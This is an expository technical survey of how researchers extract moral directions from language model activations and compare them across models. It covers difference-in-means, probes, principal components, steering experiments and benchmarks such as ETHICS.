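# Similarity of Moral Concept Representations Across Language Models

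## What it would mean for two models to represent morality alike

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It turns each sentence it processes into long lists of numbers that carry information about the sentence, such as its topic and grammar. Researchers have found that these numbers also carry moral information. For example, the numbers for a description of a theft differ in a consistent way from the numbers for a description of a gift. They may not differ in the same way in every model, because companies build their models to different designs and may train them on different text. This matters because a tool that detects or adjusts moral content in one model can work on another only if the two models have some structure in common.

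### How a model holds a concept

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. The numbers a model computes for a piece of text at a given layer are called the text's activation at that layer. Pythia-70m, a small research model, has six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, while large models have residual streams of thousands. Many studies record the activation at the last token, because only that activation can draw on the whole text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14 models.

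Just as a list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 512 numbers marks a point in a space of 512 dimensions, where geometry works the same way. A direction is a line through that space along which one property, such as wrongness, increases. The simplest way to find one, called the difference in means, is to average the activations for one set of texts and subtract the average for a contrasting set.

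$$v = \text{mean}(h_A) - \text{mean}(h_B)$$

For a "care" direction, Yu and colleagues use scenarios about care as set A and scenarios about other moral concerns, or about breaches of social convention, as set B. They scale $v$ to length 1 and score a new text by projecting its activation $h$ onto it. A large positive score, $v \cdot h$, means that the text lies far along the direction. Another way to get a direction is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from activations, and use its weight vector. Several directions together span a subspace, which matters if one direction is not enough to describe morality.

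Cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, to see whether the output changes as predicted.

A base model is trained only to predict text. Training it further to follow instructions produces an instruction-tuned model. Models from one developer that share a design and training recipe, such as Llama or Qwen, form a family. The 14 models that Yu and colleagues studied are seven pairs from four families, each pair consisting of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The pairing is useful because moral structure in a base model must come from its training text, whereas some of the structure in an instruction-tuned model may come from what its developer rewarded.

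### Why raw vectors from two models do not match up

We can't tell whether two models represent wrongness alike by computing the cosine between their wrongness directions. A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose model A represents three concepts with the vectors below, and model B represents the same concepts with those vectors rotated by 90 degrees.

| Concept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
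| cruelty | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| betrayal | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| hammer | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The cosine between "cruelty" in A and "cruelty" in B is 0, as if the two were unrelated, and "hammer" in A has exactly the same coordinates as "cruelty" in B. But the rotation changed none of the angles between vectors within a model, only their coordinates, so both models have the same cosines: 0.8 between cruelty and betrayal, 0.6 between betrayal and hammer, and 0 between cruelty and hammer.

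*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) trains the same autoencoder several times from scratch. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and this one compresses each handwritten digit to two numbers. The angles between vectors agree across the resulting layouts, but the positions differ.

There is a mathematical reason to expect that the axes of two transformers' internal representations won't line up. As *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, explains, rotating everything the layers write into the residual stream and reversing the rotation wherever they read from it leaves the model's output exactly the same (after some bookkeeping for the steps that rescale activations). The text-prediction objective therefore doesn't favor one set of axes over another. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found,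 however, that individual coordinates in trained models are not wholly arbitrary, probably because Adam, a standard training algorithm, scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. This gives the axes some meaning within a model but doesn't make them line up across models.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured how far apart the axes end up in nine copies of Pythia-70m that differ only in their random starting point. McCann fed the same text to two copies and computed the rotation that best mapped one set of activations onto the other. By a standard measure of distance, these rotations were on average 31.99 from no rotation, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a vector and its randomly rotated version is typically only about 0.04 in magnitude. A tool trained to reconstruct one copy's activations did worse on another copy's middle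 and later layers than guessing the average, but it recovered 85 to 99 percent of the variance after the fitted rotation was applied.

Even after correcting for the rotation, the individual features McCann tracked fired in only moderately similar patterns across copies, with mean correlations between 0.25 and 0.44. The copies were all of one small model, and McCann leaves tests on models above 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to future work. Models from different families also often differ in width, and the cosine between a vector of 512 numbers and one of 4,096 is undefined.

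Researchers compare the relations between items within each model. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes each item by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of anchor items, so that different models' representations can be described in the same terms. Other researchers compare whole tables of similarities. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

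### Three claims that need separate evidence

"These two models represent morality alike" can mean at least three things, and discussions often slide between them.

Representing morality alike can mean that both models contain information about right and wrong. Researchers test this by training a classifier, called a probe, to distinguish right from wrong using a model's activations. If probes succeed on both models, both contain the information. But researchers train a separate probe for each model, so both probes can succeed even if the models arrange moral concepts differently. One model might represent care as close to fairness and another might represent it as close to sanctity, and the probes would work equally well on both.

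A stronger claim is that both models arrange moral concepts in the same pattern, with the same ones close together and the same ones far apart. Testing this requires comparing the similarities between concepts in one model with those in the other, using enough concepts. Six moral concepts have only 15 pairwise similarities, and two models could group them in roughly the same way without having much else in common.

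A further claim is that both models use the direction in the same way when they answer. A matching pattern does not show this, because a model can hold information that its later layers never use. Testing the claim requires steering along the direction or deleting it in each model, then comparing what changes. Similar answers do not show it either, because models can do the same task while dividing the work differently among their components. McCann found that three of four retrained copies of a toy transformer that checks brackets passed a strict test of behaviour. But predictions from the original about how much each component mattered correlated with the measured effects in the copies at only 0.52 to 0.69.

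Yu and colleagues test these questions separately within each model. They first check whether the direction for each concern separates posts that people labelled with that concern from other posts, then how the concerns relate to one another, and finally whether steering shifts the model's moral judgements. A claim about two models also requires comparing their results.

A philosophical objection also applies to the claim about arrangement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a match in internal structure does not by itself determine what the structure represents, and that with enough possible correlations, some will match by accident. It calls for analyzing how a system uses a representation in a task. This seems right for moral concepts, because a cluster of similar vectors could reflect cruelty, unpleasantness, or the vocabulary of crime reports, and the pattern alone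 is not enough to distinguish them.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known reason to expect agreement between models. It proposes that neural networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts; here images and text are the shadows. The hypothesis concerns the relations among a model's representations, which arbitrary rotations don't change. In the example on the project page, a text model and an image model count as aligned if "apple" is about as similar to "orange" in the text model as a picture of an apple is to a picture of an orange in the image model.

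They offer three reasons for convergence:

- Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
- Larger models can express more solutions, and so are more likely to reach the best one if it exists.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and the authors conjecture that larger ones do so more strongly.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. Two events then co-occur equally often in pictures and in text. For a certain class of learners, the learned similarity between two events equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often they co-occur and how often they would by chance. An image learner and a text learner of this class would therefore learn the same similarities.

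Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike, and that better language models aligned more closely with vision models. However, the language-vision score, which measures the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours for the same items, reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions behind this result carry very similar information by design, which most data do not. Researchers also dispute whether the trend survives better measurement, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines this question.

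Moral concepts are a hard case for the hypothesis because wrongness, unlike colour, can't be learned independently from text and from images. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same layout of colours from words that occur together in text and from pixels that occur together in images, and both layouts resembled human colour perception. A camera can record one person hitting another, but no sensor records that the blow was wrong. Language models learn about wrongness from what people write about it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with a reviewer's example, that it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their proof requires each view of the world to contain the same information, and they say that abstract concepts will require a more nuanced version of the hypothesis.

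Some of the pressure towards convergence should still apply, because every model trained on advice columns or court reports has to predict moral judgements to predict the next line. But the resulting similarity may come from the writing the models share. As Quanta Magazine points out, models trained on the same data may grow alike only because they get better at capturing its quirks; agreement between models trained on different datasets is stronger evidence of convergence, and agreement across types of data is stronger still. Evidence across types of data is mostly unavailable for morality, which is one reason to use concrete concepts such as "hammer" as a baseline. It was also not obvious in advance that text prediction would teach a model much about morality. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) made this point using the philosophical distinction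 between what is and what should be.

### Two sources of moral test material

Any comparison depends on the texts that researchers feed to the models, and most studies of moral representation draw on one of two sources.

In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) set out a psychological theory that people are born prepared to learn several kinds of moral concern, each a response to a recurring problem human ancestors faced, and that cultures build different moralities on top of these. Care is a response to the need to protect children, fairness to the need to gain from two-way partnerships, loyalty to the need to form coalitions, authority to the need to get along within hierarchies, and sanctity to the need to avoid disease. Haidt later proposed liberty as a sixth. Graham and colleagues call the theory descriptive because it sets out what people moralise about and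 takes no position on who is right. They expected their list to change.

The theory sorts the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are "individualizing" foundations, which protect the rights and freedoms of individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" foundations, which *The Moral Foundations of Desired Cultural Tightness* describes as preserving larger groups through duties, loyalty and purity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) places liberty with the individualizing group. Researchers can test whether a model reflects this grouping, in which case care should lie closer to fairness than to authority.

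Evidence from people supports the individualizing and binding groups better than the exact list of five foundations. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed questionnaire answers from 11,496 people and found that five-factor models fit poorly. Their own model split loyalty into clan and country and separated purity from sanctity, but kept the two groups as higher-level factors. Language models also learn from the writing of people who weigh the foundations differently. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), liberals relied more on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five foundations more evenly.

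The other source is ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks and colleagues built around five strands of moral thought. Paid workers wrote most of the scenarios.

| Part | What the model must judge | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 27,000 examples |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits a person's conduct in a scenario | 40,000 scenario-trait pairs |
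| Deontology | Whether an excuse for not meeting a request, or a duty that supposedly comes with a role, is reasonable | 25,000 examples |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it | 23,000 pairs |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done what they describe | 21,000 scenarios |

The ETHICS benchmark deliberately leaves out hard dilemmas. Hendrycks and colleagues had other workers relabel the examples and discarded those on which the workers disagreed. In the commonsense part, they also avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment. They collected their data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, so two models that agree on ETHICS agree on cases where people from those countries already mostly agree. The utilitarianism part ranks scenarios by pleasantness. One of its pairs compares eating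 a sour apple with eating a laundry detergent pod, and a model can rank these correctly without any notion of wrongdoing.

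## Extracting a right-versus-wrong direction from one model

Comparing two models' moral directions requires a direction from each, and researchers obtain one from labelled texts like those in ETHICS. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two sets of texts that differ morally and in as little else as possible.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, and record each text's activation there.
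3. Estimate the direction from those activations.
4. Score new texts by projecting their activations onto it.
5. Compare the scores with people's judgements of the same texts.
6. Steer the model along the direction and see whether its answers change.

The procedure took shape gradually, and the early studies skipped some of these steps.

### Scoring actions by their closeness to "yes" and "no"

Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues introduced the Moral Choice Machine in 2019. *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) describes it more fully. The method relies on a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The encoder was the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose embeddings have 512 numbers. The method did not use a right-versus-wrong direction.

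To score an action such as killing people, they embedded the question "Should I kill people?" and two opposite answers, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". The score is the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$\text{score}(q) = \cos(a_{\text{yes}}, q) - \cos(a_{\text{no}}, q)$$

A positive score means the question lies closer to "yes". The score is an average over ten wordings of the question, including "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?", because the wording affects the result.

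They tested the method on 100 verbs, which they picked from about 20,000 using a separate set of word vectors trained on news text. They rated each verb by its average similarity to pleasant words, such as "sunrise" and "friend", minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones, such as "vomit" and "murder". The 50 highest-rated verbs became the "Dos" and the 50 lowest the "Don'ts". The Moral Choice Machine's scores for the 100 verbs correlated with these ratings at 0.73.

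Both numbers come from text, so the correlation does not measure agreement with human judgement. A high correlation is also easier to get with verbs from the two extremes than with verbs from the whole range. Some verbs on the lists are merely pleasant or unpleasant rather than right or wrong. For example, the Dos include "brunch" and "picnic", and the Don'ts include "rot" and "suppurate".

The scores reflected context. "Kill time" ranked above "kill mosquitos", which ranked above "kill people". But "pursue the truth" scored −0.049, almost as low as "murder" at −0.051. The boundary between Dos and Don'ts fell at about −0.02, so an action with a slightly negative score could still belong with the Dos.

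Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, applied the same scoring to Sentence-BERT, a version of the language model BERT adapted to produce sentence embeddings. The correlation with the word-association ratings rose to 0.88. The group also retrained the Universal Sentence Encoder on older books and other collections, which bears on the role of training text.

### A moral direction in BERT

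A right-versus-wrong direction can score any sentence, while question-and-answer scoring works only for phrases that fit the template. *Language Models have a Moral Dimension* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) extracted such a direction from BERT and tested it against people's answers.

They started with 64 verbs, ranging from "murder" and "steal" through "eat" and "go" to "smile" and "thank". They put each verb into the ten question forms, averaged the ten embeddings, and ran a principal component analysis on the 64 averages. They took the first principal component, $m$, which is the direction along which the averages spread out most, as the moral direction. A phrase with embedding $u$ gets the score $u \cdot m$, which they rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

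For the human side, 29 students answered "yes" or "no" to 117 questions about actions, with and without context. The scores along the direction correlated with the share of "yes" answers at 0.78. In a later round with 234 online participants from ten countries, the correlation was 0.79. Some individual scores were still far off:

| Phrase | Score along BERT's direction | Students' score |
|---|---|---|
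| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Killing time | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stealing money | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Helping old people | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having savings | 0.1 | 1.0 |

They compared this with question-and-answer scoring on three encoders. Scores from averaged GloVe word vectors, an older technique that ignores word order, correlated only weakly with the students' answers. The Universal Sentence Encoder's scores correlated more strongly and BERT's more strongly still, but BERT's direction had the strongest correlation.

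The first component accounted for 25.64 percent of the variance among BERT's verb embeddings. The second and third were essentially uncorrelated with the students' answers (0.03 and −0.01), which supports treating the first as the moral direction. In the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component accounted for only 12.11 percent of the variance, and the group found no single clear moral direction.

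Principal component analysis uses no labels, so the moral information comes from the choice of verbs. To check how much this choice mattered, the group repeated the analysis with three random sets of 64 common English verbs. The resulting directions correlated with the students' answers at 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. A second set of clear Dos and Don'ts, with no verbs in common with the first, gave a component that correlated with the original one at 0.92. The method is therefore reliable only when someone has picked verbs that differ mainly in whether people approve of them.

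Schramowski and colleagues used BERT's direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2, rather than to steer BERT itself. They scored each possible continuation along the direction and discarded those that fell below a threshold. With prompts that were already toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71 to 31 percent at a threshold of 0. This shows that the direction is useful for rating text, but it can't show whether BERT itself relies on the direction, because BERT was used only to score text that GPT-2 generated.

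### Three estimators and what each is sensitive to

More recent studies usually take activations from the residual stream of models that generate text. They estimate directions in one of three ways. Here $h_i$ is the activation of text $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right act and 0 for a wrong one.

One is the difference in means, here $v = \bar h_{\text{right}} - \bar h_{\text{wrong}}$. Another is a logistic probe, the most common kind of linear probe, which estimates the probability that a text describes a right act as $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)})$. Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights:

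$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The weight vector $w$ is the direction. The first principal component ignores $y_i$ and finds the unit vector along which the activations vary most around their overall mean $\bar h$:

$$m = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_i \big(u \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, with two right acts at (2, 1) and (3, 2) and two wrong acts at (−1, 1) and (0, 0). The right acts average (2.5, 1.5) and the wrong acts average (−0.5, 0.5), so the difference in means is (3, 1). Dividing this by its length, √10, gives the unit vector (0.949, 0.316).

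Scoring a new act at (1, 3) starts with subtracting the midpoint between the two averages, (1, 1), so that zero falls halfway between right and wrong. That leaves (0, 2), and projecting it onto the direction gives 0 × 0.949 + 2 × 0.316 = +0.63. The act falls on the "right" side, entirely because of its second coordinate.

On these four points, the first principal component is also (3, 1), since most of the spread is between the two groups. A logistic probe with a very light penalty gives a direction close to (2, 1), which is the direction between the two nearest points from opposite groups, (0, 0) and (2, 1). A heavier penalty moves the probe's direction towards the difference in means.

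Now suppose the second coordinate mostly reflects how formal the writing is, and the texts vary a lot in formality. Move the right acts to (2, −3) and (3, 6) and the wrong acts to (−1, 5) and (0, −4). The group averages stay exactly where they were, but the three estimators now disagree:

| Estimator | Direction, original points | Score of (1, 3) | Direction, spread-out points | Score of (1, 3) |
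|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.63 | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.63 |
| Logistic probe, very light penalty | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | (0.99, 0.11) | 0.22 |
| First principal component | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.63 | (0.04, 1.00) | 2.00 |

The first principal component now measures formality. The difference in means is unchanged because it depends only on the two averages, but any average difference between the two sets of texts, including one in length or topic, becomes part of the direction. The probe gives less weight to a coordinate that varies widely within each group, but it can use any cue that happens to separate the training texts. When there are more dimensions than texts, some direction will almost always separate them perfectly, so success on the training texts is little evidence that the probe has found a right-versus-wrong direction.

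The problem with principal components also appears in real activations. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) used *Moral Stories*, a dataset of short narratives that each pair a moral action with an immoral one. The strongest component of the differences within these pairs carried only 7.5 percent of their variance. A subspace chosen by a variance threshold discriminated nothing, so the study used differences in means instead.

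The extracted direction depends heavily on the texts used, even with a single estimator. The same study computed separate difference-in-means directions from fables and from ETHICS. The fables direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the study's pooled moral direction, and the ETHICS direction had one of 0.36, an angle of about 69 degrees. Two researchers could extract quite different "moral directions" from the same model, so a comparison between models has to use the same texts and estimator for each.

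*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) shows how a probe can pick up wording. Shi took everyday scenarios from ETHICS and two other collections and asked whether each action was acceptable. Half the questions cited a social rule and half asked about consequences. In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Shi trained one logistic probe to separate acceptable from unacceptable actions and another to separate the two kinds of question. In Qwen, both probes were 100 percent accurate on held-out items.

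However, a classifier that only counted words also reached 100 percent at telling the two kinds of question apart. Shi then wrote 32 items with new phrasing. On these, the activation probe for question type fell to 59 percent and the word-counting classifiers to 50 and 44 percent, while a search for hand-picked keywords got 75 percent. This test covered how the question was framed, not whether the action was acceptable, but the acceptability probe got its perfect score on the same templated items, so that score is weak evidence that it would work on ordinary prose.

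### Choosing the layer and the token

With a generative model, unlike a sentence encoder, researchers have to choose a token and a layer. Shi used the last token of the prompt and chose the layer with the Fisher ratio, which measures how far apart two groups' scores lie relative to their spread:

$$J = \frac{(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^2}{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the two groups' scores on held-out texts, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the variances of those scores. In Qwen the ratio peaked at 5.58 at layer 10 of 28 and fell below 1 by layer 15.

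The Fisher ratio identifies the layer where the groups are easiest to tell apart. Yu and colleagues instead choose the layer for steering by a dose–response criterion, based on how the model's output changes as they steer more strongly. The two methods can pick different layers, because information can be easy to read at a layer where changing it has little effect.

### Steering as a causal check

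Steering can show whether a model uses a direction when it answers, but the steering strength has to suit the model. Activations are much larger in some models than in others, so the same multiple of a unit vector can be a small change in one model and an overwhelming one in another. Shi used a strength of 60 in Qwen and 2 in Llama to make the change about the same size relative to each model's activations. A probe's weights $w$ may also need converting before they are used for steering. Shi trained the probes on activations in which each coordinate had been divided by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so the direction in the original activation space is $w/\sigma$.

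A large enough push in any direction will change some answers, so random directions are a useful baseline. Shi measured how much each push changed the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" answers. At a strength of 40, the direction for question type changed this log ratio by 1.72 on average, and two random directions changed it by 0.78 and 0.64. The direction for question type therefore had a real effect, but random pushes of the same length had effects more than a third as large.

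More surprisingly, steering Qwen along the acceptability direction raised the measure by 1.11 for acceptable actions in questions that cited a rule, but lowered it by 0.41 for acceptable actions in questions about consequences. If the model used this direction as a general signal that an action is acceptable, the measure should have moved the same way in both cases. The probe had classified the held-out items perfectly, but this accuracy did not predict the effect of steering.

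### Moral history and choice in eight models

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, ran a more thorough steering test. They asked whether a character's past conduct affects what a model chooses when playing that character, even if the past is irrelevant to the choice. The eight instruction-tuned models they studied came from five families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters.

In one item, the model plays Alex, whose utility company has credited him €30 by mistake, and must choose whether to return all, half or none of the money. Before the choice, the prompt mentions something good, neutral or bad that Alex did last week. La Cava and Tagarelli drew 360 of these past actions from a collection of everyday behaviours that people had rated, keeping only those with at least 80 percent agreement among raters, and paired them with 120 decisions. They also rotated the answer labels so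 that a model's preference for the letter A would not be mistaken for a moral preference.

In most of the models, the history alone changed the probability of the most moral option. In Gemma 2 9B, this probability was 15.4 percentage points higher after a good history than after a bad one. In OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model, it was almost the same after both.

They then computed the difference in means between prompts with a good history and prompts with a neutral one. The prompts in each pair share a decision and answer options, so those cancel out in the subtraction. The direction concerns a character's past good conduct, which is narrower than right and wrong in general.

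They computed a candidate direction at every layer except the last, both at the end of the history and at the end of the prompt, and used a validation set to choose which one to keep. The direction had to make the moral choice more likely when added and less likely when subtracted, and both effects had to be larger than those of a comparison direction derived from pleasant events with no moral content.

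On held-out items, a prompt with a good history scored higher along the direction than one with a neutral history at rates ranging from 0.585 in OLMo 2 1B to 0.936 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.5 by chance. In seven of the eight models, the chosen steering layer was not the layer where the two kinds of history were easiest to separate.

The main steering test left the neutral prompt unchanged and added or subtracted the direction at a tenth of the typical activation size. Adding it raised the probability of the moral choice by up to 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16.4 points. The probability moved as intended, by a statistically clear amount, in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and sign. In seven models, adding the direction had a larger effect than putting a good history in the prompt.

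The effect was especially strong on one item, in which Gemma 2 2B had to decide how long Casey would hold a friend's place in a queue. Without steering, the model gave the most helpful option a probability of 30.3 percent. Adding the direction raised this to 99.5 percent, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 0.9 percent. Steering changed Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities less. It multiplied the model's odds of choosing as intended by more than 11, but changed the average probability of the moral choice by less than 3 percentage points, with confidence intervals that included zero.

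The moral direction also had a larger effect on probability than the pleasant-events direction in 14 of the 16 combinations. This comparison is stricter than one with a random vector because it tests whether any favourable content would have the same effect. But La Cava and Tagarelli chose each layer partly because the moral direction did better there, and the pleasant-events direction might have done better at a layer chosen for it.

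The final test used 200 decisions from *Moral Stories* to check whether the same directions worked on new material. In five of the eight models, adding and subtracting the direction both moved probabilities as intended. In OLMo 2 1B the effect reversed, and adding the "good conduct" direction made the moral choice slightly less likely.

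## Deciding whether morality is one direction or several

The methods described so far look for only one moral direction, so they return only one even if a model has several. Suppose two models score cruelty as wrong and generosity as right to the same degree, but only one also separates broken promises from harmful outcomes. Their right-versus-wrong directions would match almost perfectly, and comparing only those directions would miss the difference. Researchers therefore need some idea of how many moral directions each model has before comparing them.

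### Three possible arrangements

Most work on this question uses ethical theories. Deontology judges an act by rules and duties, utilitarianism by its effects on welfare, and virtue ethics by the character it shows. A model might place all of these judgements on one good–bad axis, or it might give each theory a separate, largely unrelated direction. The theories might also have distinct directions that all lie in a small shared subspace, say three or four dimensions out of 4,096.

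Researchers can measure the angle between two theories' directions, test a probe for one theory on texts about another, or steer with one theory's direction and look for changes in judgements that belong to another. In the simplest case, the results would look like this:

| Arrangement | Angle between directions | Probe tested on another theory | Steering with another theory's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
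| One axis | Near 0° | Works | Has the same effect |
| Separate directions | Near 90° | Close to guessing | Has little effect |
| Distinct directions in a shared subspace | Clearly above 0° | Works in part | Works, perhaps unequally |

Real results can be harder to interpret, because two directions may differ in ways that don't affect the model's answers. For example, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees, so someone measuring angles would count two directions. But if the model's verdict depends only on the first coordinate, someone steering the model would count one, because a push of length 1 along either direction changes the verdict by 0.8.

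The same caution applies to moral foundations, for which Yu and colleagues found distinct directions.

### Probes trained on one theory and tested on another

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) studied six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. For each model, they trained one logistic probe on last-token activations for each of the five parts of ETHICS, then tested every probe on all five parts. They did this at a layer 65 percent of the way through the model, where probes transferred best. This gave 25 accuracies per model, 20 of which measure transfer to a part the probe was not trained on.

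In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained and tested on the same category reached about 95 percent accuracy on virtue and 84 percent on utilitarianism. Accuracy was much lower when probes were tested on a different category. The deontology probe got 67 percent on virtue, and the commonsense probe got 51 percent on justice, which is about chance. The probes' predictions also stayed confident when they were wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't reduce ethics to one good-bad dimension, because if it did, every probe should transfer about equally well.

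They put particular weight on asymmetry, meaning that transfer works better one way than the other. In Mistral-7B, for example, the virtue probe did moderately well on other parts, while the other probes did little better than chance on virtue. An angle is the same in both directions, so asymmetry can't come from the angle alone. A small example shows where it can come from:

| Theory | Right acts | Wrong acts | Probe direction |
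|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3), (1, −3) | (−1, 3), (−1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |

Theory A's probe uses only the first coordinate, and it classifies both of B's acts correctly. Theory B's probe adds the two coordinates. It gives 4 and −2 on A's right acts and 2 and −4 on A's wrong acts, so it classifies two of the four correctly. Transfer is perfect from A to B but no better than guessing from B to A, only because A's texts vary a lot in the second coordinate, which could be something morally irrelevant, such as length.

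A bigger problem with reading the table as a map of moral concepts is that the parts of ETHICS use different questions, and a "yes" doesn't always mean "good". In the virtue part, "yes" means that a trait fits the behaviour, and the trait can be a vice. In the utilitarianism part, the label recorded which of two scenarios, A or B, was more pleasant, and Xu and colleagues ordered the scenarios at random. Even a model with only one good–bad axis would therefore show poor transfer between some of these parts.

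Xu and colleagues later ran checks that weaken their case. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly, so the probes evidently relied in part on the wording of the benchmark's templates. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred answer A or B, but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate.

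They still regard the uneven transfer as a robust finding because, they argue, surface cues would transfer uniformly. That would be true of cues common to all five parts, but cues tied to one part's template would produce the uneven transfer they found.

Xu and colleagues did find one result that connects the probes to behaviour. When the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed about a scenario, the model's answers tended to vary more from one attempt to the next. The correlation was 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. We would expect this if the two directions carried different information that affected the choice. However, a hard scenario could also cause both the disagreement and the inconsistency, and they did not control for difficulty.

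In all six models, probes do well on the part of morality they were trained on, transfer unevenly to the other parts, and transfer best at a similar depth. But virtue stands apart in both Qwen models, despite a tenfold difference in size, while in DeepSeek the commonsense probe fails on every other part. Xu and colleagues describe these patterns model by model but don't score how closely the models' tables match.

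### Distinct directions with similar effects

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (2026), a study from the machine-learning conference ICML, supports the third arrangement. It covers six moral systems in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system has its own geometrically distinguishable direction, but all the directions lie in a low-dimensional "endorsement subspace", and steering with one system's direction can substitute for steering with another's.

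The substitution is unequal, and how well it works depends on the moral system it targets. The two directions from the earlier example show how this might happen. If the verdict also depends slightly on the second coordinate, with weights (1, 0.2), then pushing along (0.8, 0.6) raises it by 0.92, while pushing along (0.8, −0.6) raises it by 0.68. Under another moral system the second weight might be negative, and the second direction would then have the larger effect.

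The authors recovered the subspace in base models, so it originates in text prediction. They attribute its later reshaping to supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model on example answers, rather than to the subsequent training on people's preferences between answers.

"Across 13 models" here means that the same kind of arrangement appears in each model. It does not mean that the pattern of angles between the six systems is the same in every model. Showing that would require comparing the angles across models.

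How interchangeable two directions are also depends on what the researcher measures. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, scored the reasons that models gave in free-text answers. They built a Kantian vector from the difference between activations under an instruction to apply Kantian deontology and activations under a neutral instruction, which asked for a decision and its reasons. They built a utilitarian vector in the same way. They then steered three models with each vector, and another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory.

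If the Kantian vector carried specifically Kantian reasoning, it should raise the Kantian score more than the utilitarian vector does. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, it hardly did. Averaged over the two theories, the matching vector's advantage stayed below a twelfth of a point, the smallest gain that Xu and Sun counted as useful. But asking for a theory in the prompt separated the two scores by three quarters of a point to a full point. At the stronger setting, between a twentieth and a third of the paired vectors produced identical answers.

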